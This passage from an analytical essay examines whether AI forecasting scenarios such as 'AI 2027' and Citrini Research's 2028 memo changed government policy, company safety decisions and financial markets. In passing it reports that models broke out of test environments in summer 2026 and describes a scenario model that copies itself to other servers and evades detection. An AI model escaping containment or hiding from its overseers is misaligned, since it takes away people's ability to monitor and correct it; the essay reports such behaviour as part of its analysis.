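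The findings on caveats in news are more encouraging. Bott and colleagues (2019) found that caveats in science news communicate caution without lowering interest. In a study by Jakob Jensen (2008), 601 people read news reports about cancer research and trusted the scientists more when the scientists themselves explained the limits of their work. In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC's news site, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly, while vaguer verbal warnings reduced it more. A review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) found that reporting measurement error rarely damages trust, but reporting that experts disagree with one another often does.

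These results suggest that *AI 2027* could have displayed its numbers much more prominently without losing many readers, for example by putting "About one chance in five of moving this fast" under the title. But the studies did not test whether people repeat a caveat when they describe an article to someone else, which is when most of the doubts in *AI 2027* were left out.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the original wording matters at that stage. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 university press releases on health research with the news stories that followed. When a release exaggerated a finding by claiming that one thing caused another, 81 percent of the news stories did too, against 18 percent when it did not. The comparison doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but it fits what happened here, where reporters mostly repeated the year in the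 title and left out the footnote.

None of these experiments used an AI scenario. The closest was Hoes and Gilardi's, in which headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, but they did not vary whether the headlines expressed doubt. Researchers could run such an experiment fairly cheaply. They could give some readers *AI 2027* as published, others a version with the odds under the title, and others a version without a year, then ask them all when they expect AGI and how sure they are. A second group could read only summaries written by the first.

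### Doubt as a reason to act

Marcus told his readers that they could "rest more easily" now that the date had moved. Whether they should depends on how long the preparations take. Suppose that a government began a three-year project to secure its data centres in April 2025. On the invented forecast above, the chance that AGI would arrive before the project finished was about 38 percent, and it falls to about 28 percent after the forecaster moves ten points to the last row. That gives the government some more time, but hardly justifies cancelling the project.

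Anthropic went further in May 2025 and acted on a danger it had not confirmed. Its safety policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company would apply them to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not determined that the model had this ability, but it was the first model for which the company could not rule it out.

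The doubt came partly from a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, about two and a half times the 25 percent averaged by those with only the internet. Anthropic considered the increase too large to dismiss, though not large enough to show that the model was dangerous.

The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check questions and answers and block those about such weapons. The company also limited how fast data could leave its servers, because stealing a model's weights means copying a very large file. It kept the option to relax these measures if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

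The same trial would have led to the opposite decision under a different rule. If a company must add protections unless it can show that a model is safe, an unclear result means more protection, but it changes nothing if the company must add them only after somebody shows that the model is dangerous. The cigarette executives of 1953 relied on the second kind of rule when they called for more research, and so do people who want better evidence of harm before governments regulate AI.

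Waiting for more evidence makes sense when it will arrive before the damage could, and when acting now would be expensive or hard to undo. Anthropic's classifiers were less of a burden than a pause, and customers could use Opus 4 from the day it was announced. "We cannot rule it out" was a good enough reason to add a filter, but it would be a poor reason for a ten-year halt or a crash programme to beat China, because supporters of either policy can find something that nobody can rule out.

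Anthropic also based a second decision on a forecast. Its policy has another threshold, for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which is met if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. On 10 November 2026, in an amended S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its general rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

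In 2025 the company could not tell what an existing model could do. In 2026 it was judging models that did not yet exist, so no test could confirm or refute its judgement. Such a rule has the advantage that it can take effect before the danger arises.

The filing is only moderate evidence of how worried Anthropic is. A false statement in it could bring legal penalties, but companies list risks freely in such documents because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. The rule also relies on each company's own forecast, so a rival with the same data as Anthropic but a more optimistic forecast could conclude that it had not reached the threshold.

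## Whether scenarios change what governments and investors do

Suppose a minister receives *AI 2027* in May and asks parliament in June for money to secure data centres. An outsider could not tell whether the scenario changed the minister's mind or only provided a vivid way to ask for money the minister already wanted. The minister may not even have read it, and may have acted because spies had just stolen from a local AI company.

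Dated private records would be the best evidence of whether a scenario changed a decision. If a draft budget written before the scenario already includes the money, the scenario wasn't the reason for it, although it may still have won over some undecided legislators. A decision that repeats an unusual detail from the scenario is also good evidence of influence, because other causes probably wouldn't have produced that detail. Without such records, a researcher can compare people or companies that the scenario should have affected with similar ones that it shouldn't have. The order of events is weaker evidence. It can rule out a scenario as the cause of an earlier decision, but a decision made soon after a scenario appears may be a response to other events at the time.

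### Citrini's memo from 2028

The best-known claim that an AI scenario moved money is about Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, also known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which came out on Sunday 22 February 2026. The essay takes the form of a memo to investors dated June 2028. In it, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. The damage comes from AI that does its job well and cheaply, not from AI that escapes or disobeys anyone.

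The trouble starts when coding tools become so good that a company can threaten to build its own version of software it rents, and the vendor has to cut its price. The vendor lays off staff and spends some of the savings on AI. Its customers do the same, and the vendor loses more revenue because a customer that cuts 15 percent of its staff also cancels 15 percent of its licences.

In the essay's example, a company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs have fallen by $15 million, so weak sales give it a reason to buy more AI. The people it laid off spend less. They were well paid, and the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Other companies then lose sales and replace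 more workers with AI, and the process repeats with "no natural brake".

In the scenario, AI agents that shop for people also ruin companies that profit from customers' habits. An agent compares twenty delivery apps instead of opening DoorDash, and pays in a way that avoids the 2 to 3 percent fee on credit cards. Debt then turns the slump into a financial crisis. Investment firms had lent heavily to software companies, partly with the savings of life insurers' annuity customers, on the assumption that subscriptions would continue. When the software companies default, the insurers are in trouble too, and investors begin to doubt that the $13 trillion of American mortgages will be repaid, because many depend on white-collar salaries.

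The preface calls this "a scenario, not a prediction". At the end, the memo returns to February 2026, and Citrini Research says it is certain that some of these events won't happen and equally certain that machine intelligence will keep improving. The memo gives no probabilities. But it names dozens of real companies and includes invented headlines with dates and the names of real news agencies. These details make the story easy to picture, and a nervous investor can see from them which shares to sell.

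### The falls of 23 February

Share prices fell the next day, with the S&P 500 down 1.0 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average down 821 points, or 1.7 percent. Vlastelica and Ford, in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, say the selling began after the essay came out. Bloomberg suggested in *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The Wall Street Journal called the essay one of the factors. The Financial Times, in a passage also quoted by Fortune (2026), described a market where blog posts now move shares, "or at least where people think that they do".

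Other reporters explained the day's losses without citing the essay. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), a market report for the Associated Press, does not mention Citrini. On the Saturday, President Trump had announced that he would raise a new tariff on imports from 10 to 15 percent, and the European Union then paused its approval of a trade deal. On the Monday, Anthropic said that its coding tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. The investor and author Nassim Taleb warned of bankruptcies among software companies. Blue Owl, which lends to such companies, had restricted withdrawals the week before.

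The table lists some of the day's largest falls alongside these explanations. The figures come mostly from *Stock Market Update* (2026), a daily report by the financial news service Briefing.com.

| Company | Fall | In the essay? | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Anthropic's announcement about COBOL |
| Datadog (software) | 11.3% | No | General fear of AI competition |
| CrowdStrike (security) | 9.8% | No | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
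| KKR (investment) | 8.9% | Yes | Blue Owl's limits on withdrawals |
| Capital One (cards) | 8.8% | Yes | None that the reports mention |
| American Express (cards) | 7.2% | Yes | None that the reports mention |
| Ares (investment) | 7.0% | No | Blue Owl's limits on withdrawals |
| Blue Owl | 3.4% | Yes | Its own limits on withdrawals |

The "800-point drop" is a poor measure of the essay's effect. The Dow weights companies by share price, so at the time a one-dollar change in any of its shares moved the index by about six points. IBM, which the essay never mentions, fell by $33.78 a share, taking roughly 208 points off the index, a quarter of the day's loss.

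The card companies' losses are better evidence that the essay influenced investors. *Stock Market Update* doesn't name the essay either, but it attributes the losses to fear that AI would reduce spending by people with high incomes. The essay makes the same argument, which is not an obvious reason to sell American Express on the day of a tariff announcement. The pattern is less clear among the investment firms, because Blue Owl, which the essay names, fell less than Ares.

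The essay came out while the market was closed, so traders could only react to it and Saturday's tariff news at the same time. Investors had also been worrying about AI for weeks. On 12 February, ten days before the essay, the S&P 500 fell by 1.6 percent as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt, according to Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026). Five days later, Flight (2026) wrote in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that such fears were driving markets. The essay probably directed an existing fear at delivery and card companies and added somewhat to the day's losses, though nobody can say by how much.

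In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman also says the essay "may have played a role". He compares it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who were already anxious about the Depression and the approach of war. The media scholars Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938, and the essay's effect may have been exaggerated too.

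### What the economists objected to

Citadel Securities (2026), the large trading firm where Flight works, answered the essay within two days. It pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier and that the share of people using AI at work every day was barely changing. These figures show that the slump had not begun, which the essay also says in its last lines. They are better evidence against a collapse in 2026 than against one in 2028.

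Another objection applies whatever the date. Citadel Securities argues that the loop does have a brake, because replacing millions of workers would take far more computing power, and the rising demand would raise its price until some people were cheaper than AI. How soon that happens depends on how fast chips and models become more efficient, and the essay assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper.

The second objection is about where the money goes. An economy's output always equals the total spending on it. If output rises from 100 to 104 while consumer spending falls from 70 to 67, spending by companies, governments and foreign buyers has to rise from 30 to 37. The essay's scenario is consistent with this, because AI investment booms in the early chapters and output is shrinking by 2027. But the wages that workers lose become someone's profits, so the scenario depends on the owners spending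 and investing too little of those profits, and on the government doing too little to make up the difference.

Krugman adds that if AI lowers prices, people who keep their jobs have more left to spend. He could imagine AI causing a recession only if the losers had large debts and had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, and he saw no evidence of that. The essay's chapters on software loans and mortgages are meant to describe this situation, but the defaults in them are invented.

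The essay's claim about who gains from AI has more support and could be right. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause" of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named it, thinks another such pause began in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s. But output kept growing during the original pause, so that period is not a precedent for a crash.

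Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, dismissed the essay as "an interesting piece of science fiction" and said its claim about jobs contradicted basic economics, according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*.

### Bond prices around 30 model releases

Researchers can separate the effect of AI news from that of other events by averaging over many dates, since tariffs and snowstorms are unlikely to keep falling on the same days as AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this with the yields on US government bonds, the returns investors get for holding them. The latest version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Government bonds have no direct link to AI,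 so a change in their yields suggests that investors have changed their view of the future of the whole economy.

A simplified version of the theory is:

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ (rho) is how much people prefer money now to money later, and g is the expected growth of consumption. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. δ (delta) is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings useless, such as human extinction or limitless abundance. People who expect to become rich or to die soon save less, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. So r should rise if investors came to expect either an AI boom or an AI apocalypse.

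Long-term yields dropped around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain this by repeating the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They also split the releases by whether the median forecast date for a form of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier or later around the same time. The table gives P values for Treasury and inflation-protected bonds together, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

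| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 that brought the AGI forecast closer | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 that pushed it back | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The fall occurred mainly around releases that suggested faster progress, which makes coincidental timing a less likely explanation. Yields still fell when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three releases, and when they accounted for economic surprises and stock market swings. A stricter test, which shifts the bond data in time instead of drawing random dates, gives weaker results for the full set of releases (0.080 and 0.150). An earlier version of the paper, which covered only 2023 and 2024, also reported falling yields.

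The direction of the change is hard to reconcile with the view that investors are pricing in extinction. With γ at 2, a typical release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme event. Neither is a conclusion one would expect investors to draw from a better chatbot. A change in the chance of extinction alone can't explain the data either. Investors would have no use for ordinary or inflation-protected bonds after extinction, so both prices should change by the same proportion, but at long maturities ordinary bonds gained more.

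Andrews and Farboodi mention several explanations that don't depend on lower growth. If AI makes wealthy people richer, they may put much of the money into safe bonds. AI could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The data aren't enough to choose between these explanations. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone could download.

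The study is much better evidence than the Citrini episode that investors take transformative AI seriously, but it measured their response to new models, and nobody has run the same test on scenarios. It also found no clear effect on the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares. On 23 February the yield on ten-year government bonds fell by about 0.05 percentage points. Yields also fell in the study and in Citrini's story, but investors frightened by a worsening trade dispute buy government bonds too, which lowers yields.

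A worst-case AI scenario might raise money for the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, presents a model, developed mostly by AI agents, of a sudden advance that raises total output by half but halves ordinary households' share of it, leaving them with 75 percent of what they had (0.5 × 1.5). AI shares would pay well in that event, so households in the model buy them as insurance. If the event has a 1 percent chance each year, AI shares cost about twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. A higher chance of extinction reduces the effect, because shareholders would not be alive to collect the payout. The model shows how fear of job losses could raise AI share prices, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

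Investors may also respond more to what governments do about a danger than to descriptions of it. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts the risks in financial news into four groups and finds that the stock market responds to them differently. Coverage of one group peaked mainly around political events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. A scenario that helped to pass a law could affect share prices years later, when people no longer connect the two.

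### From a commission's report to the chip controls

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Among other measures, it recommended that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, partly by restricting exports of the machines that make them.

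The Biden administration's chip controls followed 19 months later, in October 2022. The commission and the administration had people in common. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, took a senior White House post on technology and national security in 2021. Seth Center, formerly a senior adviser on the commission's staff, later became the State Department's deputy envoy for critical and emerging technology.

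The dates somewhat weaken the case for this path. Matheny left to run RAND in the summer of 2022, before the controls came out, and Center started his job in January 2023, after they came out. Matheny could still have shaped the policy while officials were preparing it, but his job title doesn't show that he did, or that he relied on the commission's report.

A speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, is more revealing. Three weeks before the controls, he spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. He said staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and America needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. So the administration was in close contact with the commission's former leaders, but it went beyond the target they had set in 2021.

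| Link | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Report to officials | A commissioner and a staff member took government posts | They persuaded colleagues to adopt the report's ideas |
| Officials to chip controls | Sullivan explained the new aim to the commission's successor | The controls would have been weaker or later without the report |
| Report to defence budget | The Pentagon asked for more money for AI | The report caused the increase |

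Washington was already moving in this direction before the commission finished. The first Trump administration had cut off the telecoms company Huawei from many chips and put the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on a trade blacklist. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 controls by citing nuclear weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses, none of which requires AGI. The commission probably gave the policy some of its arguments and advocates, but much of the policy might well have happened anyway.

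The budget is even weaker evidence. The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI for the 2022 fiscal year and $1.8 billion for each of 2024 and 2025. The request had doubled, but it was still less than a quarter of the $8 billion the commission wanted, and ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine had also given officials new reasons to spend. For 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, a category that consists largely of drones. Comparing this figure directly with the earlier AI requests would greatly overstate the increase.

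### Washington, Beijing and London in the autumn of 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, newspapers around the world carried warnings about extinction. Six days later President Trump dismissed the idea that AI could destroy humanity, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Within three weeks he had changed course, at least in public. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes an AI task force he announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

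In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* quoted him as telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

The alarm may have contributed to this change, but so may other events: models had broken out of test environments that summer, AI was solving famous problems in mathematics, midterm elections were approaching, and Trump was negotiating with China. An intelligence chief could use a task force to study Chinese projects as easily as to prevent a loss of control. Notes from the meetings that created the task force would be better evidence than the order of the president's remarks.

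Talks with China produced similar language. After a summit in September, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles one of Xiao Qian's proposals, though that doesn't show anyone took it from her essay. When Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said AI should stay "always under human control".

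The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Part of the idea predated the autumn's alarm, since Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

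The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to repeating a capability scenario. In a speech on 30 November, published by his office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on the subject.

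Researchers had discussed self-improving AI for decades before it drove the plot of *AI 2027*, so the speech can't be traced to any one story. It shows that the idea has reached a head of government, but its effect on British law is less clear. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

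### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its main rule would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

A scenario would not meet that standard. Officials would need evidence about a particular model, much of it held by the developer, and a reason to expect the harm soon. In *AI 2027*, one model could copy itself to other servers and evade detection, but its makers couldn't tell whether it ever would. A judge could reasonably call that danger catastrophic but not imminent, and by the time it was imminent, a court order might be useless.

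Anthropic acted on weaker evidence in 2025, when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. There is a fair argument for requiring stronger evidence before a government imposes a ban. A filter affects customers little, while a ban could ruin a company, and under a looser rule an official could block an unpopular developer merely by describing a disaster. But a government that has to prove imminent catastrophe can't do much about the dangers Amodei describes in his essays.

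Safety campaigners called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because it would not require people who evaluate models to have a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

### Famous scenarios and obscure ones

Few people have heard of the scenarios with the clearest effects. Anthropic's threat model for biological weapons came with a rule about what to do when tests were inconclusive, and anyone can trace how the threat model led to the trial and then to the filters on Opus 4. The AI Futures Project changed its priorities after drafting a treaty that nobody could verify. In both cases, the people who studied the scenario could also make the decision.

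Famous scenarios usually lack such a path. *AI 2027* reached millions of people, including Vice President Vance, by his own account, but no public record shows that it changed American policy. No government has adopted the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, or the slowdown in *AI 2040*. Citrini's story includes a tax on AI computing to support displaced workers, and the official reaction was to call the essay science fiction. Aschenbrenner did invest according to his own scenario, but he already believed it.

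Some effects may be undocumented or still to come. The chip controls came 19 months after the commission's report, and *AI 2027* was only 20 months old in December 2026. Officials also rarely record which essay persuaded them. The record so far supports a modest influence. Scenarios have helped to bring loss of control into official speeches, given supporters of existing policies new arguments, and probably moved a few share prices for a day. There is little evidence that any famous scenario changed a major government decision.
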